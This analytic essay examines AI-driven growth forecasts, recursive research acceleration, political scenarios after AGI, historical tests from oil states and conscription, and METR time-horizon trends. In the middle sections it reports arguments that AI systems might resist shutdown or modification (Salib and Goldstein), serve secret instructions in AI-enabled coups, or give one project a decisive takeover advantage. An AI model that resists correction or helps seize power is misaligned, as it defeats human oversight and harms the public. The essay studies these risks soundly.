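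Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, give the fullest explanation of how that could happen. The two economists are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They point out that even this is large, since growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in fifteen years. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in that time and a hundred times as rich in thirty years.

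Moll and Imas say that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

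Erdil and Besiroglu's model produces growth of 30% a year with no new technology, which suggests that the last assumption is unnecessary. The first two assumptions are harder to drop, because machines that never leave the laboratory produce nothing and, as Quiggin argued about computing, industries on which people spend little add little to growth.

Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year up to 2033. That threshold is far above their own baseline, so they could win even if growth reached 12%.

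### Land, pipes and water mafias

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay for the magazine *Persuasion*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that a lack of intelligence is what limits growth. He argues that growth depends on making real objects, and that engineers have to build a design, watch it fail and change it. He thinks no machine could ever simulate the physical world well enough to skip this. He also writes that if China, America and Europe grew by 10% a year, they would soon run out of farmland, water and energy.

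Fukuyama states both claims too strongly. He himself mentions AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and spares biologists many slow experiments. Resource use need not rise as fast as output, since people can spend more on medicine or software without using more farmland. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who argue from physical limits rarely estimate how much growth those limits would allow, and Fukuyama's essay gives no figure.

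Fukuyama's political argument is better. An engineer at an AI company told an audience that AGI would soon bring clean water to poor cities. Fukuyama replies that people already know how to build a good water system. Residents do not want to pay more for water, union members fear for their jobs, and shopkeepers object when workers dig up their streets. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he writes, but would have no way to overcome them.

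That conclusion holds if the machine only gives advice. It is less certain if the machine can also negotiate, persuade voters or run the city's administration. But local opposition already affects AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

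Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether AI research had reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

1. The return to research. They put it at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled.
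2. The effect of better algorithms on capability. They put it at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. The effect of capability on research, meaning how much more research a company gets done for each extra point. Almost no direct evidence exists on this.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

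To estimate the actual figure, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made programmers more productive. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

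The uncertainty in these numbers is larger than the gap between them. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is very likely too high. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to one estimate in the paper. If only that third became four times as productive, total research effort would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and the gain per point would be 3%.

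Other inputs lead to the opposite conclusion. One recent estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold each year, not threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which a gain of 9% would exceed. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

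A second calculation suggests that the threshold is still some way off. Earlier research implies that one extra index point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of the same model. If so, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers for the loop to sustain itself. No company publishes this share, but it is rising fast. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing used for coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. These figures measure how much companies use AI rather than how much they discover with it.

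Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues cite two other Anthropic results. The company's engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared research decisions by people and AI, its model Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

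Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The two findings are compatible because code is only one input to research, and more code does not always mean better ideas. Even if AI made every researcher four times as productive, the calculation from salary costs implies that total research effort would rise by about 60%, well short of a doubling.

The pace of progress is an unreliable sign of self-sustaining improvement in AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If this number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation. An AI company could pass this point before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Rapid progress can also have other causes. World Commerce Review notes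 that the stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, and more chips would improve AI even if AI contributed nothing to research.

An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI system that depends on two algorithms, each using half of its computing power. If AI improved one of them until it needed none, the whole system would become only twice as efficient, as in the example of an economy with half its tasks automated. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, compare today's AI agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements in algorithms may also help only with more computing power, so a company with a fixed supply of chips could run out of useful gains.

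Even a lasting acceleration might not reach the rest of the economy. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop could speed up these narrow skills without helping much with messier work. In a series of questions from October 2026, collected by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu argued that intelligence is general and suited to its surroundings, and that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead.

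### Which premises history can test

Historical evidence is most useful for estimating the return to research, because economists have decades of data from many industries. These data confirm Thorstad's claim that ideas usually become harder to find. But the return ranges from about 0.3 for the American economy, which is below the threshold, to about 5 for chips, which is above it. Forecasters therefore need data on AI research itself, which go back only a few years.

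Farming is also a historical example of what happens when machines take over part of the economy. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were on farms, and today fewer than 2% are. Food became cheap and plentiful. With their extra income, people spent more on housing, health care and education, where productivity rose slowly, and overall growth stayed near its old rate. This fits the prediction of the bottleneck argument and is evidence against inferring explosive growth from rapid progress in a few industries.

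The record of how fast people can build is less favourable to sceptics. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries catching up with richer ones. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978, so neither construction nor politics rules out such growth. However, China could copy existing technology, and its growth was still only a third of the explosive rate. China also shows that fast growth need not overturn a state. Hundreds of millions of people left farming for other work, but they still lived mainly on what they earned, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

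No historical case tests the premise that machines could do every important task. Steam engines needed stokers, computers needed programmers, and economists have measured elasticities only in economies where people did the remaining work. Matt Clancy, Besiroglu's opponent in the debate, warns that a model's simplifications become less safe as it moves further from the conditions it was designed to explain. An economy without human workers would be about as far from those conditions as possible.

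## 2014–2026: Arguments that superintelligence would remake markets, law and the state

Growth models can describe an economy without human workers, but they do not specify who would own its output or who would govern. Since 2014, philosophers, economists, lawyers and company leaders have tried to answer those questions. Many of them assume that rulers have historically granted rights when they needed people's labour, taxes and military service. Research on oil states and mass armies only partly supports this assumption.

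### One winner or many competitors

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers two outcomes. In the first, the world comes under a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls such matters as taxation and territory. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, or a machine that enforces a few rules and otherwise stays out of sight. The argument has four steps:

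1. One AI project reaches superintelligence before its rivals.
2. Its AI improves so quickly that the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world.
3. The project uses its lead to stop anyone else from catching up.
4. States lose their sovereignty to it.

The second step depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its closest rival. With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every two years, four times if it doubles every three months, and 67 million times if it doubles every week.

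In 2005 Bostrom cited a historical trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city states, nation states and international organisations. If the trend continued far enough, it would end in a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and he thought this more likely than not. But the European empires broke up in the twentieth century, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today. States cooperated more over the same period, but no higher authority replaced them.

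In the online comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as examples of a small group with better technology taking over a large territory. Others replied that the conquerors had also relied on disease, hostages and thousands of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could recruit human allies too. This is a fair reply, but it makes the outcome depend on politics as well as a technical lead.

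The American nuclear monopoly is a better test. It lasted four years and did not give the United States control of the world. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to. Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast and unexpected progress could give one project a decisive lead, but without such progress, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional.

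The idea has spread beyond philosophy, usually in a milder form. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. A coalition with that advantage might leave most states in place. Its rivals would have a reason to sabotage the leading project before it succeeded.

Bostrom's second outcome has no single winner. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on it, gives the following steps:

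1. Companies can cheaply copy machines that do any human job.
2. Employers pay people no more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages may fall below what a person needs to live on.
3. The owners of capital receive all the income.
4. If every new AI system can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until each has barely enough to keep running.

The summary adds the conditions of little regulation and strong protection of property. The forecast therefore assumes that the institution of private property stays intact while the labour market collapses.

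Horses are Bostrom's main historical case. Ploughs and carriages made them more useful, and then tractors and cars replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. The comparison shows that technology can first raise the value of labour and later destroy it. But people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote to tax them, so the fate of horses is weak evidence about what people would accept.

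The economist Tyler Cowen expects machines to remain complements to people. People who work well with machines would grow rich and hire others as coaches, companions and personal servants. That hiring could keep wages up if customers insist on human service, but otherwise machines would take those jobs too.

### Owning capital when nobody needs labour

Altman (2021) proposed a way to share the income in an essay called "Moore's Law for Everything". He reasoned as follows:

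1. AI does more and more work, and the price of many kinds of labour falls towards zero.
2. Goods become cheaper, while income shifts from workers to the owners of companies and land.
3. Governments can no longer reduce inequality by taxing income, so they tax companies and land instead.
4. Every adult receives a share of the proceeds.

As historical evidence, Altman compared life 15, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 years ago and concluded that technology follows an exponential curve. But if each interval brought a comparable amount of change, progress was faster than exponential. Choosing dates that increase tenfold at each step also makes progress appear to accelerate, for the same reason as in Kurzweil's countdown chart.

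Altman's plan relies much less on the curve. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. He assumed that American companies, then worth $50 trillion, and private land, worth $30 trillion, would each double in value in ten years, then lose 15% because of the tax, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that amount would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Altman gave the figure as about $13,500.

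Company values had doubled every decade on average for a century, so most of this sum requires only ordinary growth. The timetable is more ambitious because Altman suggested applying the full rate only after the economy had grown by 50%, which would take more than sixteen years at 2.5% annual growth but about a year and a half at 30%.

His technical forecast has held up well. He expected software to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and by 2026 it did both. Politicians have moved more slowly. Angelo (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI was still urging Washington to shift taxes from labour to capital. The company also proposed a public wealth fund that would pay returns to citizens, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a plan for AI companies to donate shares, which industry sources put at 1–5%.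 Senator Bernie Sanders's rival bill would require them to hand over 50%.

Alaska has a small version of such a fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, leaving each resident with $1,022. The state constitution protected the fund's capital but not the dividend. Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, mainly to stop voters from awarding themselves too much. Alaska's experience suggests that people who live on a dividend would also need protection against cuts.

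Economists disagree about how much income would move from workers to owners. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts capital's past share of income in developed countries at 20% to 40%. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that workers still receive about 60% after the automation since the Industrial Revolution. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* explains why full automation could be different. If machines can do everything people do and outnumber them, the machines' owners will earn more in total than workers, just as all the world's non-Italians together earn more than Italians. The main objection, which the essay also discusses, is Imas's point that customers want some performances to come from people.

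Owning shares might protect people's living standards without preserving their influence. Suppose today's owners hold all the capital and their wealth grows by 5% a year, while total capital grows by 20% because new companies and AI systems capture most of the gains. After twenty years the original owners are 2.7 times as rich but hold only 7% of the total. Similarly, many British landowners stayed rich during industrialisation while their control of Parliament weakened. By one count, their share of the country's millionaires fell from 88% between 1809 and 1879 to 33% between 1880 and 1914.

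*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues the opposite, that AI would make those who already hold power more effective and harder to displace, while society would have less reason to care about everyone else. The two views disagree only about which owners would win, and under both, a household with modest savings would have little say.

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo doubts that even large owners are safe. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, starts from the money that firms keep for expansion:

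Retained earnings = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is output, w the wage, L labour, K capital, δ the rate at which capital wears out, g taxes, and i what firms pay to households that own capital. Firms that keep more of their output can grow faster, so in a market with few political limits, the firms that pay the lowest wages, taxes and dividends outcompete the rest. Eventually i falls to zero, and owners lose their income much as workers lost theirs.

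This conclusion does not follow from the equation alone, because retained earnings still belong to shareholders, who can sell their shares or replace directors who never pay them. Pueyo also has to assume that owners lose control of automated firms.

Pueyo's objection to Bostrom's optimism is stronger. Bostrom suggested that in an astronomically rich economy even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that growth might consist mostly of virtual services while land and energy still limit the food supply. Machines and their owners could then bid up food prices, and a tiny share of total income might not buy enough to eat.

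### A century of new law in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that institutions could fail simply because events moved too quickly:

1. AI systems come to do as much research as all human researchers, and the amount they do then grows about 25-fold a year.
2. The world makes a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.
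3. Human thought, elections and court procedures do not speed up to match.
4. Governments make lasting decisions about new weapons, digital beings and resources in space without time to learn from mistakes.

The 25-fold figure is the product of two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. One year after AI research effort matched human effort, people and AI together would do 26 times as much research as people alone had done. Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year, so it would take 83 years to grow that much.

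Progress would lag behind research effort as ideas became harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect smaller gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development and particle physics.

Their historical evidence is a thought experiment that compresses the events of 1925–2025 into ten years. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If people's minds did not speed up too, it would be as though they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have made a quite different and much riskier decision.

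Governments have sometimes responded faster. The United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020, and two weeks later Congress passed a relief act worth more than $2 trillion. Legislators could act quickly because they used familiar tools such as cheques, loans and unemployment benefits. Nuclear arms control was less familiar, and the first treaty to limit nuclear tests came eighteen years after the bombing of Hiroshima. If events had moved ten times as fast, governments would have had less than two years to write that treaty.

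Property in space falls between these cases. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory there, and a 2015 American law lets US citizens own resources they extract. These rules have hardly mattered because nobody has been able to extract much. If AI-designed machines could, the first company to arrive might take resources on a scale that neither the treaty nor the law was written to handle.

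Digital minds would cause a more basic problem. A participant in the *Superintelligence 17* discussion pointed out that many people believe everyone should be able to vote, almost everyone should be able to have children, and nobody should be able to buy an election. If copies of a digital mind counted as its children and each had a vote, a rich candidate could buy an election by paying for copies. A country would have to give up at least one of these principles for digital minds.

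### Legal persons and obedient agents

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a narrower set of rights in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). Relying mainly on game theory, they argued that an AI system with its own goals would have reason to resist people who could switch it off or change it at will, and that people who expected resistance would have reason to act first. If the system could own property and enforce contracts, both sides might gain more from continued trade than from conflict. The proposal works only while the AI system still wants something that people can supply or fears something they can do.

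Companies are the closest precedent for granting AI legal personhood. Britain let businesses become legal persons by registration in 1844 and gave their shareholders limited liability in 1855. Companies could then own property and sue, but Parliament did not give them a vote in national elections. Legislators can therefore grant some of the rights of legal personhood and withhold others, and doing so for companies did not overturn the law. But companies act through people, whom a court can jail. Some American states have barred AI from legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

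In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents duties without necessarily giving them rights. They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that obey their owner even when the order is illegal. They want developers to design agents that refuse such orders, at least where the agents could do serious harm. Governments have long expected something similar of soldiers and officials, who cannot excuse a clear crime by saying they were ordered to commit it.

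Such a design would help to keep existing law in force, but only while the law deserved obedience. A government that controlled its parliament could legalise persecution and then order law-following agents to carry it out. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders on grounds of conscience, but an agent that considered only legality would obey them.

### Rulers who no longer need people

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries more about the people who control AI than about AI that escapes control. He describes a worst case, not the future he thinks most likely:

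1. AI and robots replace workers, professionals and soldiers.
2. A country's wealth and military strength no longer depend on the size, health and skills of its population.
3. Surveillance and virtual entertainment make protest rarer, and automated police make it easier to suppress.
4. The elite stops paying for schools, pensions and a basic income, and democratic institutions collapse.

Carvalho takes his main historical evidence from Acemoglu and Robinson, who argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to avoid revolution. He adds that governments built welfare states partly to head off socialism. In this account, elites feared strikes and riots because they depended on workers for production, but they made concessions only if they also believed they could not win by force.

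He also compares the AI elite with feudal lords, who still needed peasants, stewards, clerks and blacksmiths. His argument has a gap, because lords depended on peasants for centuries and often kept them as serfs. Dependence alone did not bring peasants rights; they also needed a way to withhold their labour or threaten their rulers.

Governments might also collect less tax. Today, a family that owns a car factory pays taxes on its profits, wages and purchases. If it used the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, hardly any transactions would be left to tax.

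Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases helped suppress later protests. This supports the third step of Carvalho's argument, though these governments still employed large numbers of human police.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a more sudden danger in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025):

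1. Governments or AI companies give military and administrative work to AI systems.
2. A leader makes those systems loyal to him, either openly or through secret instructions, or keeps the most capable ones for himself.
3. He uses them to seize power, and no longer needs soldiers and officials to cooperate.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, of which almost exactly half failed. One reason coups fail is that soldiers refuse orders. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of loyal machines would remove this obstacle, though machines designed to refuse illegal orders could be an even stronger one. Which of these happened would depend on who designed the machines and who could inspect the design.

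*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people might lose control without any coup:

1. Companies, governments and the media replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better.
2. Organisations that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not.
3. Institutions that no longer need people's work or taxes have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area weaken people elsewhere, as when rich automated companies pay for lobbying or AI-made culture changes what voters want.

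Kulveit and colleagues set no date, so a missed deadline can't refute them, but their argument implies that certain changes should appear along the way. In OECD countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue, mostly from wages. If governments came to rely mainly on taxes from AI companies, the third step would become more plausible.

### States that become too weak or too strong

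Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, feared the opposite. His 2023 essays "AI and Leviathan" argued that private groups would adopt AI faster than government agencies and escape their control. He cited ride-hailing apps as one example of a small-scale regime change. Uber let anyone with a car compete with licensed taxis, and the price of a New York taxi licence fell from over $1 million to less than $200,000 within about five years.

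Uber broke up an old licensing system, but the city kept its power to license and later recovered some of its authority. In 2018 it stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers.

Justin Bullock, Hammond and Séb Krier put both dangers together in "AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" (2025). They borrowed Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives only while state and society are about equally strong:

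1. AGI gives new powers to government agencies and to private groups.
2. If agencies gain more, automated surveillance and decision-making free the state from its citizens' control.
3. If private groups gain more, people turn to them for services and protection, and the state loses its authority.
4. A free society survives only if the two sides keep pace with each other.

The framework allows for both outcomes, so neither could refute it. It is more useful for judging particular policies. For instance, if a tax office used AI to audit everyone, courts and journalists would need comparable tools to oversee it. Different parts of one state could also leave the corridor on different sides. For example, a government might watch its own citizens closely but be unable to regulate a foreign AI company.

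### What oil states and mass armies show

If rulers respect people because they need them, rulers with another source of income should grant fewer rights. Oil provides a test because it brings in large revenues and employs few workers. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil for the same reason.

Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he calculated that oil states were 50% more likely than others to be autocracies. Kevin Tsui studied oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than on politics. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its expected level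 thirty years later.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this research in 2011. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no tendency for a country to become less democratic as its resource income rose. This suggests that something else about oil states, such as a history of weak institutions, explains much of why they are less democratic than other countries. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic after governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken most of the profits.

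That reply fits the premise well, because oil should free rulers from depending on their subjects only when the rulers receive the money. It also limits what the evidence can show about AI. Oil seems mainly to have helped existing autocrats survive. Norway was already a democracy with strong courts and parties when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one.

The Gulf monarchies are harder to reconcile with the view that states provide for people because they need their labour. Almost nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work but cannot vote and seldom become citizens. The state depends far less on its own citizens' labour, yet it gives them public jobs, housing and health care. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the region, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending. Fear of revolt, kinship and the rulers' wish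 to be seen as legitimate explain this generosity better than any need for workers. An AI elite might also pay people without needing their labour but, judging by the Gulf states, it could do so without giving them much power.

The history of mass armies is a test of the premise about military service. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made very large armies practical in the nineteenth century by letting governments move and supply them. Later in the twentieth century, missiles and other precise weapons made such armies less useful.

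Voting rights expanded during roughly the same period. Britain's electorate rose from 7.7 million to 21.4 million in 1918, after millions of men without a vote had fought in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

But many governments conscripted men without giving them much say. Prussia had conscription from 1814 and kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. Russia made all men liable for service in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. France also needed women to work in its arms factories during the First World War, but its Senate rejected women's suffrage in 1922, and women did not get the vote until 1944. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war.

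In a worldwide history of the vote, Adam Przeworski found that poorer men mostly gained it when unrest threatened those in power, while women often gained it because parties wanted their support. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen likewise found that, between 1820 and 1938, European governments were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions broke out in other countries. Military service could add to the threat because it taught men to use weapons and act together, but governments also responded to other threats.

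The end of mass armies is the strongest evidence against the fear that people will lose their rights once states no longer need them. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, France ended compulsory service in 2001 and Germany suspended it in 2011. None of them took away the right to vote as a result. People who already had rights could defend them through elections, courts and unions.

However, those governments still needed workers, taxpayers and human police to control crowds. AI could quickly remove the need for all of them, which has no historical precedent. The record supports a limited version of the premise. Rulers who do not depend on their people can more easily refuse them rights, but established rights can last for decades after one reason for granting them has gone.

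### If growth stays ordinary

Several of the arguments do not depend on explosive economic growth. Carvalho's scenario has no growth take-off, and he thinks measured output might even shrink. The table shows how each argument would fare if world output kept growing at about 3% a year.

| Argument | With ordinary growth |
|---|---|
| One project becomes a singleton | Much weaker, unless military or research AI improves rapidly while the wider economy does not |
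| Wages fall to the cost of machines | Survives if machines can do nearly every job, with less new wealth to share |
| Altman's fund | Could still pay about $13,500 a head on his assumptions, but the full tax would start much later |
| A century of progress in a decade | Fails in its full form, since that much technology should raise output |
| AI personhood and law-following agents | Survive, because they depend on what agents can do |
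| AI-enabled coups | Survive if AI can replace soldiers and key officials |
| Carvalho's elites and gradual disempowerment | Survive, but people would have more time to respond |
| States that become too weak or too strong | Survives, because agencies and private groups could still adopt AI at different speeds |

If growth stays ordinary because jobs that AI cannot do hold it back, the people who do those jobs can still strike, and governments still need their taxes. The arguments that wages will collapse and that states will no longer need their citizens are then much weaker.

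Scarce energy, land or raw materials could also keep growth slow, even if machines can do every job. People would then lose their bargaining power without gaining the new wealth that was supposed to compensate them. Pueyo's warning about food prices applies to this case, and Altman's dividend would have to come from an economy growing no faster than today's.

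## 2024–2026: Extrapolating the measured progress of AI

Most forecasts that wages will collapse and states will neglect their citizens assume machines that can do nearly every job. Since 2024, forecasters have tried to predict when such machines will arrive by extrapolating measurements of AI itself. These measurements are much better than population estimates for the ancient world, but the most-cited series goes back only to 2019.

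### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He wrote that the claim required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase. His argument has four steps:

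1. AI companies increase the computing power behind their leading models by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or roughly threefold.
2. Better algorithms save computing power at about the same rate, so "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year.
3. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. In ability, he compares GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.
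4. About five more OOMs by the end of 2027 should bring another jump of the same size, to the level of an expert.

He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps. A model might learn to reason before it answers, use a computer or work on one project for weeks, which would make it more like a remote colleague than a chatbot.

The first two steps rest on real data, although two rates of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year add up to only four OOMs in four years. Reaching five requires spending on chips to grow faster. The weakest part is the jump in ability, because school ages are not a measurement. Adding the twelve years between a four-year-old and a 16-year-old again gives a 28-year-old, who is not necessarily an expert.

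Aschenbrenner admitted that his error bars were large. Companies were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall, though so far it has not. He expected models to master GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored about 88%, compared with about 80% for experts. The AI remote colleague he forecast has been slower to appear. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

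### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces school ages with working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do most of the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
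3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the task length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

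In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply that b is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 95% success only on tasks of about four minutes and 99% on tasks of about half a minute, though these two estimates are only illustrations. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that even the 80% figure is not independent of the 50% one, because both come from a curve with only two parameters.

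The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers were also new to each task, so an employee who knew the project might need much less time.

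METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but with very different time horizons.

### How much depends on the fitting window

METR (2026) refitted the trend in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

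METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. To reach a working month, or about 167 hours, the horizon must double about 3.8 times (log₂(167/12)). That takes 338 days, or about 11 months, if it doubles every 89 days, and 745 days, or about two years, if it doubles every 196 days. The table also gives the dates for a working year of 2,000 hours.

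| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The choice of window moves the first date by 13 months and the second by more than two years, and the gap widens for later dates. The choice of tasks matters too. Before METR changed its tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Five months earlier, Greenblatt had estimated it at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

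No statistical rule determines which period to extrapolate from. A short, recent period reflects how companies train models now but contains few models. A longer one averages out the noise but includes GPT-2, which OpenAI trained by quite different methods. Knowing why progress sped up in 2024 would help. A common explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. Companies had spent little on it before, so they could increase that spending very quickly for a while. If this was the main cause, progress should slow towards its earlier rate once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget.

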